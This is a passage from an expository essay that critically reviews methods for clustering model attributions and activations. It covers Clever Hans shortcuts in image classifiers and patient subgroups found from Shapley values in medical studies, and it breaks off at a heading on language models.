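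Trees can also produce false splits. If the slope for $x_1$ is $x_2^2$, the model responds to $x_1$ the same way at $x_2=2$ and $x_2=-2$, but a tree that cuts $x_2$ at thresholds will put the two in different groups. VINE would cluster their curves together, though its one-split description couldn't cover both ends of the range. Comparing the curves of the finished groups and merging the groups whose curves match fixes the false splits.

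### When to group by response from the start

Grouping by response works better when the analyst already knows which changes matter and can run the model with little compute. Both conditions usually hold for advice and for what-if forecasts on tabular data. For example, a bicycle company that wants to know how a warmer day would affect demand would do better to group days by how the model's predicted demand changes with temperature.

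Grouping may be unnecessary if there is only one change to consider. A lender who wants to know which refused applicants would pass with a slightly higher income can add the raise to every application and rerun the model. This splits the applicants into two lists, with Ana and Ben on different ones. A tree is then useful for describing who is on each list.

Attribution clusters are better suited to cases where nobody yet knows what to look for. When an image has thousands of pixels, plotting single-pixel changes isn't worthwhile, but a cluster of similar heatmaps can at least suggest what to remove. With tabular data, an analyst can use both methods by clustering the attributions to find candidate groups, plotting the curves for the features that matter to the decision, and splitting any cluster where the curves diverge. If two clusters have the same curves for those features, the analyst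 can merge them for that decision.

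## Image classifiers: heatmap clusters and decision strategies

For a picture, the attribution is usually a heatmap, which shows one number per pixel as a colour. Clustering heatmaps goes back to Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They wanted to find an image classifier's decision strategies, meaning the kinds of evidence it relies on for different sets of pictures. Their best-known example is a classifier that recognised horses by a line of text in the corner of the photograph.

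### Horses and copyright tags

The researchers compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics of small image patches. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Both classifiers were very accurate on the test photographs, so their accuracy was no reason to distrust either.

In heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation, the neural network's highest values were on the horse and rider. For some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's highest values were mostly in the lower left corner, on a tag naming the photograph's source. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures and was distinctive of horse pictures. Nobody had noticed this, because people rarely look through a whole dataset of this size.

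The researchers then cut the tag out of horse pictures, which made the Fisher vector classifier's decision much weaker but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse". They call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions.

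Up to this point they had been reading heatmaps one at a time, which takes too long for a large dataset. Averaging the heatmaps is no substitute. Their average heatmap for ships just highlights the middle of the picture, although the network relies on the wheelhouse for some ships and on the sails or the bow for others. They therefore proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of interest, such as all the horses.
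2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size and shape, which speeds up the later steps and leaves fewer numbers to compare.
3. Run spectral clustering on them.
4. Look for a large eigengap, a sign of well-separated clusters.
5. Inspect the pictures and heatmaps in each cluster to see what they have in common.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse pictures fell into four clusters. The heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider in one cluster, and wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding in another. In the remaining two, they highlighted the tag, with portrait pictures in one cluster and landscape pictures in the other.

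Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy produced this summary without any human interaction. The grouping was automatic, but somebody had to look at the pictures to see that a cluster was about a tag. The evidence that the tag drove the predictions comes from the edited pictures, not the clusters. With the tag added, the Ferrari picture was classified as a horse, so the tag was enough in that case. The neural network's steady score on the cut pictures is a useful control because it suggests that the cut had not simply spoiled them. Blanking a patch elsewhere in the picture would be a better control. Testing the hurdle cluster requires the same two kinds of edit: painting the hurdle out of a horse picture, and adding one to a picture without a horse.

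The aeroplane pictures are better evidence that clustering can find something new. The neural network, which had seemed sound on horses, accepts only square inputs, so the software padded the borders of the photographs. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy found large eigengaps for the aeroplane class, and in one cluster the heatmaps highlighted the padded borders. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

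### One object in two places, two features in one place

The two tag clusters are a false split if removing the tag weakens the prediction in both, as seems likely. The split probably arises because SpRAy compares heatmaps pixel by pixel. A tag 150 pixels wide and 15 high, for example, would take up 30 per cent of the width and 4 per cent of the height of a landscape picture of 500 by 375 pixels, but 40 per cent of the width and 3 per cent of the height of a portrait picture of 375 by 500. Once both heatmaps have been shrunk to the same square, the tag covers different cells in each.

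The split did no harm here because both clusters clearly show a tag. With a less obvious feature, an analyst might report two strategies when the model uses only one.

Straight-line distance handles misaligned heatmaps badly. If a heatmap has all its relevance on a two-by-two block of pixels, 0.25 on each, moving the block one pixel to the right produces a heatmap 0.5 away from the original. Moving it two pixels increases the distance to 0.71, where it stays however much further the block moves. A heatmap with its block on the horse's head instead of the tag is also 0.71 away, so by this measure two copies of a tag that don't overlap are as different as a tag and a horse.

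Shrinking the heatmaps helps when both positions of the tag fall into the same cell of the coarser grid. But it also merges the tag with anything else in that cell, such as a hoof.

Heatmaps can cause false merges even when the pictures line up perfectly, because a heatmap shows which pixels were relevant, not which of their properties the model used. Suppose a fire engine classifier adds a shape score and a redness score, each either 0 or 1. A black-and-white photograph of a fire engine scores 1 for shape and 0 for redness, while a red van in the same position scores 0 for shape and 1 for redness. If both scores depend evenly on the same pixels, the heatmaps are identical, and no clustering algorithm can separate them. Yet converting both pictures to greyscale leaves the fire engine's total score at 1 and lowers the van's to 0.

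A routine step in drawing heatmaps makes this worse. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and analysts often add up the three attributions to get one value to display. If they then cluster those sums, they have already lost information about colour.

### From 20 classes to 1,000

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) adapted SpRAy to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million pictures. Comparing the eigenvalues of 1,000 classes by hand is impractical, so they ranked the classes by a separability score, averaged over several clusterings. The score is high when the clusters in a class are far apart relative to the spread within each cluster.

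They first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they coloured a fifth of its training pictures, left all the other pictures white, and trained a network. They kept the attributions for the three colour channels separate. To check whether a network had learned to rely on the colour, they coloured every validation picture and measured how far accuracy fell from its usual 98 or 99 per cent.

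For 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy fell below 30 per cent and the separability score was high, so the clusters correctly indicated a shortcut. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned the colour, and their scores were correctly close to zero. The score for 8 was also close to zero, but colouring the pictures often made that network answer "8", so SpRAy missed a shortcut. The high score for 1 was misleading too, because the colour confused that network comparatively little. The score may have been high because coloured and white digits produce different values in the colour channels, whether or not the colour has much effect on the answer.

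On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues inspected by hand the 20 highest-ranked classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. A high score strongly suggested a suspicious feature, but a low score didn't rule one out. They judged from pictures and heatmaps, so the features they found are only candidates, as the horse clusters were before anyone edited a picture. The candidates included watermarks on pictures of garbage trucks and the heads of mannequins wearing stoles. "Laptop" stood out in the ranking because of a large group of nearly identical pictures.

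#### Removing a shortcut

Once an analyst has sorted the pictures into those with the artefact and those without, the same paper offers two ways to correct the model. One adds the artefact to pictures of other classes and continues the training, so that the artefact no longer predicts the answer. The other leaves most of the model alone and changes its activations, which are the numbers that the neurons in a layer produce for a given picture. It assumes that the artefact corresponds to one direction *v* among the activations, where *v* has length 1, and replaces the activations *a* with

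$$h(a)=a-(v^\top a)\,v+(v^\top z)\,v$$

where *z* is the average over pictures without the artefact. If *a* is (3, 5), *v* is (1, 0) and *z* is (0.5, 4), the result is (0.5, 5). Every picture now has the same value along *v*, and the later layers can't use it to tell pictures apart. The method assumes that everything else the model needs lies at right angles to *v*.

Errors in the clusters carry over into this correction. If an analyst had marked only the landscape cluster as containing the tag, the portrait pictures with tags would count as clean. They would shift *z* towards the tag, and *v* might partly capture the difference between landscape and portrait.

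### Clustering on concepts

Researchers can also compute attributions for the parts of the network that detect particular things, rather than comparing pixels. The inner layers of an image network consist of channels, each applying one learned detector at every position in the picture. Researchers often assume that channels in the deeper layers correspond to concepts people would recognise, such as a mouth or a watermark.

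Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds on this assumption. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) explain that the method runs the same backward pass as layer-wise relevance propagation but lets relevance flow only through chosen channels. This gives a separate heatmap for each concept, even if two concepts occupy the same pixels.

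For clustering, the analyst can also add up each channel's relevance over all positions. Each picture then becomes a list with one number per concept. In the fire engine example, the lists are (1, 0) for the black-and-white fire engine and (0, 1) for the red van, so the false merge disappears. A tag adds the same amount to its channel whichever corner it is in, so the false split disappears too.

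Both results depend on channels that each detect one thing, and on the analyst's choice of layer. When Anders and colleagues clustered attributions from inner layers of their ImageNet network, the best layer differed between classes. The clusters for "laptop" and "mountain bike" were furthest apart at the input, where each class had a conspicuous artefact. The laptop artefact was a set of near-copies of one laptop, and the mountain bike artefact was a grey border with a watermark. The clusters for "swimming trunks" were furthest apart at one of the inner layers, but the two most distinct clusters there held ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The suspicious cluster, in which every picture showed a man's upper body, was the third most distinct, so an analyst who opened only the most distinct cluster would have missed it.

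### An independent test in 2026

Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy works when the suspicious pictures are rare and the misleading feature isn't a simple tag. They trained nine networks of the same type, each to answer a yes-or-no question, on versions of five datasets in which a misleading feature was correlated with the answer. Four of the datasets had 1,000 pictures each for training and validation. In one version of each, 98 per cent of the pictures in one class had one form of the feature and 98 per cent of those in the other class had the opposite form, which left ten exceptions per class. In a second version, only one class was skewed this way and the other was evenly mixed. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, was already skewed, and they used it unchanged.

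They ran SpRAy with concept relevance propagation, used the clusters to label each picture with one of the feature's two forms, and compared these labels with the true ones.

| Dataset | Valid feature | Misleading feature | Both classes skewed | One class skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (artificial) | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 82–100% | 98–100% |
| CelebA Smiling | Mouth | Strength of a watermark | 20–99% | No usable clusters |
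| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender | No usable clusters | No usable clusters |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | Signs of cancer | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | Usable in one class only | 65–100% |
| Follicles | Layers of cells | Size | 63–97% | – |

*Share of correct labels, from the worst to the best of the four groups formed by class and label.*

The worst figure, 20 per cent, is for people who weren't smiling. The clusters marked 30 of their pictures as having a strong watermark, but only six did. Ten of their pictures actually had one, so the clusters missed four. The 2019 study also involved a mark in the corner, but that was a tag that a fifth of the horse pictures had and the rest didn't. In this dataset every picture had a watermark, which varied continuously from transparent to opaque.

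Even the usable clusters took a lot of manual work. Four clustering algorithms, including k-means and HDBSCAN, almost never produced good labels, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size. The researchers instead plotted the data in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand in ViRelAy. Anders, Neumann and colleagues built this program for browsing pictures, heatmaps and clusters together (*Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, 2021). The choice of layer mattered more than any other setting. For Squares, a middle layer worked better than a deep one, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last two layers tried. Heatmaps that looked clear to a person didn't reliably produce better clusters. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the misleading feature could have reproduced all of these results.

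Some clusters formed around a feature that nobody had planted. In the tissue samples, SpRAy grouped images by whether a black bar covered part of them. In CelebA Blond, it grouped people by background colour. The comparison counts these as failures, but the network may have relied on the background, which would make those clusters correct. Nobody could check this because the dataset has no background labels.

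The comparison also measures which form of the feature a picture has, which isn't quite the same as the network's strategy. On new Squares pictures, with all four groups the same size, the network trained with both classes skewed was right 51 per cent of the time, about what it would get by using only the background. It apparently used one strategy for both bright and dark backgrounds, except perhaps for a few training pictures it had memorised. Separating bright from dark is useful for correcting the network, but it arguably splits one strategy into two.

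#### Repairs based on the clusters

Delzer and Bender then used the labels to repair the networks and averaged the accuracies of the four groups to measure the effect. With the true labels, the projection method from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* raised this average in all nine networks, by 1 to 28 percentage points. With labels from the clusters, it raised the average in all five cases where usable labels existed, by 1 to 25 points. So rather inaccurate clusters can be good enough for this repair.

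Another method, which penalises the network during further training for responding to the misleading feature, lost more of its benefit when labels from the clusters replaced the true labels. On CelebA Smiling with both classes skewed, it raised the average from 51 to 69 per cent with true labels, but only to 57 per cent with cluster labels.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the method that most often did best, needs no clusters. It edits a picture until the network's answer changes, and then a person, or a second network trained on balanced data, determines whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited picture to the training data with its original label. This is like pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari and then teaching the classifier that the picture still shows a car. The method came first on six of the nine networks when the other methods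 had true labels, but it takes much more computing and brought no improvement on one set of tissue samples. Bender also helped to develop it, so a comparison by another team would be useful.

### Grouping by internal activations

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, cluster activations instead of attributions, running k-means separately on several layers of a network. Each picture gets the number of its nearest cluster at every layer, and the sequence of numbers, such as 2→5→1, is its path. Kroeger and Bindschaedler hypothesize that the network will treat two pictures similarly if they have the same path.

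Their first test used pictures of cats and dogs. They usually pasted a red patch onto the cats and a blue one onto the dogs, and the network learned to classify the pictures by patch colour. It was right on 96.5 per cent of normal test pictures, but on only 54 per cent when the patch colours were random. Purity, the share of pictures that belong to the most common class on their path, fell from 0.96 to 0.54. These figures nearly match the accuracies, so purity added little to what the drop in accuracy had already shown.

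The patch colours on each path are more informative. One path held 4,578 pictures, of which 4,576 had a blue patch. Most showed dogs, but 52 showed cats, and at least 50 of those cat pictures had a blue patch. The path had grouped the pictures by patch rather than by animal. A third path, with 847 pictures, had mixed patch colours and about as many cats as dogs.

The researchers also measured how well a picture's path predicts the network's answer, using a network that sorts celebrities into five groups by their hair. They gave a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, only the path and had it predict the network's answer. It was right for 71 per cent of pictures when it had only the final layer, divided into five clusters, and for 81 per cent when it had the whole path. With 15 clusters in the final layer, it was right for about 90 per cent, and more clusters hardly helped. Even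 then it was wrong for about one picture in ten, so sharing a path doesn't guarantee the same output.

A picture's path can also change while the network's answer stays the same. With a moderate amount of random noise, 90 per cent of the cluster assignments stayed the same and accuracy was 93 per cent. With slight rotation, shifting and rescaling, only 77 per cent stayed the same, but accuracy was still 90 per cent. If each path counts as a separate strategy, the network often handles a picture differently after such small changes. Kroeger and Bindschaedler interpret the path changes as early signs of fragility inside the network. They may be right, but if the answer also responds to further edits as it did before, these changes are false splits by response.

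Large models have too many paths for anyone to inspect. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, four layers with 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters allow 800,000 paths, of which 28,712 occurred. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47 per cent of the pictures.

In the hair-colour network, two paths for blond hair differed only at the first layer. One held mostly women with darker blond hair against warm backgrounds, including some brown-haired women whom the network had misclassified as blond. The other held platinum-blond people against plain black or white. The researchers suggest that the background and the person's gender caused the errors. Changing the background and rerunning the network would test this. The test is needed because activations include information that doesn't affect the network's output. Clustering them can separate people by wall colour, for example, even if wall colour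 has no effect on the predicted hair colour.

Activations can also group pictures for an unexpected reason. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues studied models that learn to represent pictures without task labels in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). They used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that attributes the similarity of two pictures to pairs of features. A medical model represented X-rays of two COVID patients as similar because both had text-like annotations. An analyst who found those X-rays in one cluster could easily conclude that the model had recognised the disease.

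A classifier built on this model's representations averaged 88.6 per cent accuracy over the two classes, but on X-rays from the more varied of its two sources, it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the patients without COVID. CLIP, a general-purpose model, similarly relied on a logo in the corner of garbage truck pictures. When the researchers added the logo to every truck picture, a CLIP-based classifier's accuracy at distinguishing eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent.

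## Tabular and medical data: subgroups from clustered Shapley values

In a table of patient records, a column means the same thing for every patient, so comparisons don't suffer from the misalignment that spoils them between heatmaps. Many studies that cluster Shapley values come from medicine, where researchers usually hope to find subgroups of a disease and often begin with simulated data, because they know its true subgroups.

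### Two routes to one class

Lin and Fukuyama designed the simulation mentioned earlier so that instances could end up in the same class for different reasons. They generated 1,500 points with ten features, each spread evenly between −5 and 5. Every point has a score for each of three classes, and the class with the highest score is its most likely label. The score for the first class is

$$4x_1x_2+4x_1+4x_2+\beta_3x_3+\dots+\beta_{10}x_{10}$$

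where the β are random weights, mostly between −2 and 2. The score for the second class contains the same product but subtracts $4x_1$ and $4x_2$, and has its own random weights. The third class always scores 0.

Points usually belong to the first class when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive, and to the second when both are negative. Points where the signs differ mostly belong to the third class, whether $x_1$ or $x_2$ is the positive one. Lin and Fukuyama trained XGBoost on the labels, and it classified 90 per cent of the test points correctly. HDBSCAN then found four clusters in the Shapley values, one for the first class, one for the second and one for each of the two sign combinations in the third.

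Leaving out the eight minor features makes it easier to see why the routes separated. The features are independent and have mean zero, so each one's Shapley value is its own term plus half of the product term. For the score of the first class, the Shapley values are $4x_1+2x_1x_2$ for $x_1$ and $4x_2+2x_1x_2$ for $x_2$.

| | Point (3, −3) | Point (−3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| First-class score | −36 | −36 |
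| Shapley values | (−6, −30) | (−30, −6) |
| Change in score after adding 1 to $x_1$ | −8 | +16 |
| Shapley values without the terms $4x_1$ and $4x_2$ | (−18, −18) | (−18, −18) |
| Change in score without those terms | −12 | +12 |

The Shapley values differ between the two routes because of the single-feature terms. Without those terms in either score, the values would be the same on both routes, as in the pure product example, even though raising $x_1$ would still raise the score on one route and lower it on the other.

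Weak single-feature terms are not much better than none. With coefficients of 0.4 instead of 4, the Shapley values at (3, −3) would be 19.8 away from those at (4, −4), on the same route, but only 3.4 away from those at (−3, 3), on the other route.

These figures come from the function that generated the labels. The trained XGBoost model only approximates that function, so its Shapley values will differ. The calculation still shows why one successful simulation is weak support for using the method on patients, since nobody can tell in advance whether a disease has strong single-feature effects.

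In the simulation, the clusters also separate points that need different changes. Moving (3, −3) into the first class requires raising $x_2$, while moving (−3, 3) there requires raising $x_1$. Lin and Fukuyama did not test this on the trained model. They also tried a finer clustering, which split the first class in two, mainly by one of the minor features, and they count this as a strength of the method. But that feature is only added to each score, so the extra cluster is a false split by response, as under the lender's additive rule.

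### From clusters of patients to treatments

The same paper applies the method to 2,422 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which has tracked patients with scans and tests since 2003. An XGBoost model used 39 features to classify them as having normal cognition, mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease, and was right for 93 per cent of the test patients. The Shapley values fell into seven clusters, three of which consist mainly of Alzheimer's patients.

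Two of those three have almost the same average prediction but differ on the same two features as the pair of clusters described earlier from the 2026 paper. In one, the average attribution towards Alzheimer's is 1.91 for the Clinical Dementia Rating (the interview rating) and 0.22 for the Mini-Mental State Examination (the short test). In the other, the averages are 0.57 and 1.21. Lin and Fukuyama again suggest that the best treatment may differ between the groups.

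That suggestion combines three claims: that the model treats the members of a cluster alike, that their disease is similar, and that the same treatment would help them. Each of these could be true while the other two are false.

Lin and Fukuyama support their claim about the model with plots and averages. They did not change any patient's test score and rerun the model. It is also unclear which model the clusters describe, because each patient's attributions are an average over several models. They divided the patients into several parts, computed the Shapley values for each part with a model trained on the others, repeated this with new divisions and averaged the results. This protects against overfitting, but an analyst would have to rerun all of those models to test how the predictions respond to a changed score.

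The claim about the disease can fail even when the claim about the model holds, as it does for people with normal cognition in the same data. In the raw data, these people form two groups, which differ in how many copies they carry of APOE e4, a gene variant associated with Alzheimer's. The Shapley clustering merges the groups, and Lin and Fukuyama infer that the gene contributes about equally to both groups' predictions. The merge is reasonable for studying the model, which can predict normal cognition from test scores without the gene, but it would be a mistake to conclude that both groups face the same risk of developing the disease.

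#### Tests that define the diagnosis

The Alzheimer's clusters have a further problem, which is that the project used some of the model's features to make the diagnoses. *Surgery Is Not Associated With Early Presentation of Alzheimer's Disease* lists its criteria, which include these score ranges:

| Diagnosis | Mini-Mental State Examination | Clinical Dementia Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cognition | 24–30 | 0 |
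| Mild impairment | 24–30 | 0.5 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 20–26 | 0.5 or 1 |

*Alzheimer's Disease Assessment Scale–Cognitive subscale variants in mild cognitive impairment* adds that patients in both impaired groups had to show poor memory on a separate test. The XGBoost model's most influential features included a more detailed version of the interview rating, the short test and a memory test, so much of what it learned was probably the rule used to assign the labels.

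That rule alone could produce the two Alzheimer's clusters. A patient who scores 22 on the short test fits only the Alzheimer's range, so the model can rely on that test. A score of 25 fits all three diagnoses, so the model has to use the interview rating as well. The clusters might then differ only in which test settled the diagnosis, and perhaps in how severe the disease is. Comparing them on something that played no part in the diagnosis, such as later brain scans, would help show whether they differ in other ways.

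Two of the seven clusters consist mostly of mildly impaired patients, and the interview rating separates the two. Lin and Fukuyama conclude that the rating is a good indicator of which mildly impaired patients are at risk of Alzheimer's. The project tracks people over time, so the data would also have allowed a test of this conclusion by counting how many patients in each cluster went on to develop the disease, but they did not report such a count.

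### The same patients under three kinds of model

In their 2026 comparison, Lin and Fukuyama trained a decision tree, an XGBoost model and a neural network on the same simulated data and on data from the same Alzheimer's project. On the simulated data, the same subgroups appeared in all three models, although the models' accuracy ranged from 89 to 96 per cent.

The results for real patients were less consistent. The three models were about equally accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but only XGBoost's Shapley values formed several large, separate groups within each diagnosis. The neural network's values formed one separate group of people with normal cognition and a continuous band running from mild impairment to Alzheimer's. When Lin and Fukuyama coloured the network's plot by XGBoost's clusters, points of the same colour stayed together, but there were no gaps between the colours. They judged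 this by eye, but could have measured the agreement by clustering each model's Shapley values separately and computing the adjusted Rand index.

Even with XGBoost, the clusters differed somewhat between the two papers. The 2025 paper found seven clusters, three of them made up of Alzheimer's patients, and the 2026 paper found eight, two of them made up of Alzheimer's patients. The contrast between the short test and the interview rating appeared again but was weaker.

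The type of model may not explain the difference between XGBoost and the network, because they were trained on different patients. The network couldn't handle missing values, so Lin and Fukuyama trained it only on the 737 patients with complete records, less than a third of the total. These patients may well differ from the rest. Retraining XGBoost on the same 737 patients would show whether its separate groups remain.

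If they do survive, each set of clusters could accurately describe its own model. Trees make predictions in steps, which leave gaps between attributions, while a network's output usually changes smoothly. But the patients can't both fall into separate groups and form a continuum. Lin and Fukuyama recommend XGBoost for discovering subgroups partly because its tree structure encourages clustering. That seems to me a reason for caution, because such a model may also produce clusters when patients vary gradually.

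### Recovering subtypes that researchers already know

A direct way to test the claim about the disease is to hide known subtypes and see whether the clusters recover them. Schulz and colleagues did this with the merged classes described earlier, using a random forest classifier. They measured how well the clusters matched the original classes with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match. *A model agnostic eXplainable AI based fuzzy framework* used the same measure on jet-engine data.

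| Data | Known groups | Match from raw data | Match from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 16 classes | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Pictures of clothing | 10 kinds of garment | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Gene activity in tumours | 6 immune types | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Brain scans | 4 age bands | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Jet-engine sensors | 4 bands of remaining life | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Each of the 8,500 tumour patients had 60,498 measurements of gene activity, most of them probably irrelevant to the immune type, and irrelevant features get Shapley values at or near zero in a trained classifier. The jet engines had only 18 inputs, so there was much less to discard. Age and remaining life are also continuous, so their bands may have no natural boundaries for clustering to find.

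However, the way Schulz and colleagues built the broad classes may have made the subtypes easier to recover. They put three tumour types in one class and three in the other. The types in a class may share no gene pattern, and then the forest has to learn to recognise each one separately, which gives them different Shapley values. Patients with a single disease usually share something, such as the symptoms that led to the diagnosis. A classifier that separates the sick from the healthy can rely on what they share and ignore whatever distinguishes the subtypes, so the subtypes may have nearly the same Shapley values.

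A match with known subtypes is evidence about the patients, but it doesn't show that the forest's output would respond the same way for every member of a cluster, which Schulz and colleagues didn't test.

### Looking for subtypes nobody knows

Without known subtypes, researchers must judge clusters in other ways. Cooper, Doyle and Bourke (*Supervised Clustering for Subgroup Discovery*, 2021) clustered Shapley values for 2,479 people who had tested positive for COVID-19 and reported their symptoms. They found 16 symptom presentations and report that the clusters are well separated and that simple rules can tell them apart. This makes the clusters easy to describe, but it doesn't test whether the model responds alike to people in the same cluster. If participants recorded each symptom as present or absent, four influential symptoms would be enough to produce 16 distinct combinations, even in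 an additive model.

Cooper and colleagues left the link between the clusters and patient outcomes to future work. *Making useful clusters using SHAP values* (2022), a commentary on Cooper's method, points out that the clusters depend heavily on the chosen target. A model that predicts infection and one that predicts the need for hospital care could group the same people differently, and neither grouping would necessarily correspond to a form of the disease.

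#### Delirium after surgery

In *Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning*, Zheng, Allam and colleagues (2026) studied delirium, a sudden state of confusion that often follows surgery. They first simulated 3,000 patients with three forms of delirium, each defined by its own combination of features, and clustering the Shapley values recovered all three almost perfectly. They then used the records of 3,118 intensive-care patients aged 65 or over and divided the Shapley values into four clusters, a number they chose with physicians' help.

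To check stability, they retrained the model nine times with different random seeds and data splits. After they matched the cluster labels, the median overlap with the original clusters was above 88 per cent. This is a better check than most of these studies include, and it suggests that the grouping does not depend on one training run. But a stable clustering can still contain false merges, as in the product example, where the ten instances would land in the same cluster every time.

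In one cluster, nearly all the patients had dementia, a well-known risk factor for delirium. Zheng and colleagues take this as strong support for their approach. The cluster does show that the model learned a real risk factor, but a heavily weighted yes-or-no feature tends to produce its own cluster whether or not those patients' delirium has a different cause.

#### Migraine and equal attributions

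*Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes linking migraine features* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 171 women with migraine in Hong Kong. An XGBoost model used ten features to predict the volume of white matter hyperintensities, abnormal areas on brain scans that are associated with a higher risk of stroke and dementia. K-means on the Shapley values gave three clusters: 16 women whose predictions depended mainly on age, 96 younger women whose predictions depended mainly on migraine, and 59 women with high contributions from both.

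The model explained 22 per cent of the variance in volume, or 10 per cent when the researchers repeated feature selection within each round of testing. A model this weak can still treat the members of a cluster alike, but its clusters reveal little about the disease because it misses most of the differences between the women's brains. The largest cluster was the least stable. When the researchers resampled the data 1,000 times, that cluster's overlap with the most similar new cluster averaged 0.58, where 1 means identical membership.

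Yang and colleagues also clustered the women by the raw values of age, attack frequency, attack duration and pain. The adjusted Rand index between those clusters and the Shapley clusters was only 0.07, which they take as a sign that the Shapley clusters reflect more than age and severity. But the comparison left out household income, the second most influential feature in the model, as well as blood pressure and other features. Some disagreement was therefore likely, and the low index doesn't show which grouping is more useful.

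The paper's example patients allow an estimate of how the model responds to fewer attacks. The attributions below are in units of log predicted volume.

| Attacks per month | Attribution to attack frequency |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.567 |
| 1.67 | +0.068 |
| 8.67 | +0.073 |

The women with 1.67 and 8.67 attacks have almost the same attribution for this feature. The researchers found only small interactions, so the model is close to additive. The three values should therefore roughly trace its curve for attack frequency. On that assumption, going from 1.67 attacks to 1 would lower the predicted volume by nearly half, while going from 8.67 to 8 would hardly change it, because the curve is almost flat above about five attacks a month.

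These two women are in different clusters because of their other features, but a cluster could easily contain such a pair. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest from the curve that reducing attacks may not make a difference until it brings a patient down to the steep part. The curve is more useful than the clusters for that question, but it describes only the model, and the women's brains might not respond in the same way.

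### Whether the same treatment would help

Claims about treatment have the least evidence, although they require the most. Lin and Fukuyama conclude in their 2026 paper that solutions tailored to each group are "more effective than any general solution", but they compared no treatments. Zheng and colleagues observe that in one cluster, patients given the sedative dexmedetomidine had less delirium, and suggest that the choice of sedative may matter for this group. But doctors decide who receives a sedative, so the patients given dexmedetomidine may already have differed from the others.

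*Revealing intra-group immunotherapy response heterogeneity in metastatic urothelial carcinoma* comes closer because it uses actual treatment results. It describes 298 patients with advanced urinary tract cancer who received immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack a tumour. In four groups based on Shapley values, the cancer progressed in 100, 76.8, 22.7 and 7.7 per cent of patients.

The model had learned from the patients' responses to treatment, so differences between the clusters are to be expected, even ones that look this dramatic. Each patient's Shapley values add up to the model's prediction minus a baseline (the completeness property), so clusters of these values will tend to differ in predicted response. They will also tend to differ in actual response on any data the model fits well. New patients would provide a fairer test of whether the clusters respond differently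 to treatment.

Even a perfect prediction would not show that the drug worked better in one group than in another. Patients in the group with 7.7 per cent progression might have done well on any treatment. Researchers would need to assign patients at random to immunotherapy or an alternative, measure the benefit in each group, and compare the results. If immunotherapy cut the risk of progression from 80 to 60 per cent in one group and from 30 to 10 per cent in another, both groups would benefit by 20 percentage points despite their very different risks.

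### Clusters as hypotheses

Researchers who use these methods can reasonably answer most of this criticism by saying that the clusters only have to suggest hypotheses, which others can then check with outside data. Yang and colleagues take this position, calling their groups "hypotheses rather than validated subgroups". On this view, it matters little whether the model treats the members of a cluster alike, because a false merge in the model could still, like a lucky guess, lead someone to a real disease subtype.

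The reply is convincing as long as the researchers keep to it. They have to stop claiming that patients in a cluster got their predictions for the same reasons, or test that claim separately by rerunning the model. Somebody also has to do the checking, and the clusters should suggest better hypotheses than a simpler grouping would. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their groups improve on dividing patients by age and severity.

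*Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* builds part of this checking into its design. The researchers formed risk profiles from the Shapley values of 3,016 hospital patients who had fallen and whom the model had correctly flagged. They then assigned held-out patients to the nearest profile and recorded how many of them fell. The held-out patients played no part in forming the profiles, so a difference in fall rates between profiles is evidence about patients. It would still take a trial to show that each profile needs its own kind of prevention.

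*Location and amount of joint involvement differentiates rheumatoid arthritis* goes further, although its clusters don't come from Shapley values. The researchers measured how often patients stayed in the same cluster across 1,000 random subsets of the data, and checked whether the clusters merely reflected the habits of different physicians. They then compared how soon methotrexate, the standard drug, failed in each cluster and how many patients went into remission within a year, and tested whether the clusters held up in an outside dataset. Researchers could do the same with Shapley clusters.

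Such checks can also show that the data contain no distinct groups. The clusters in *Multi-method phenotyping of Long COVID patients using high-dimensional symptom data*, again not based on Shapley values, looked consistent under any one method but changed when the researchers used another. With 162 symptoms per patient, the differences between people were gradual. A doctor could still divide such patients into groups for convenience, but would have no reason to expect two people on either side of a boundary to need different care.

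## Language models: grouping prompts by internal attributions

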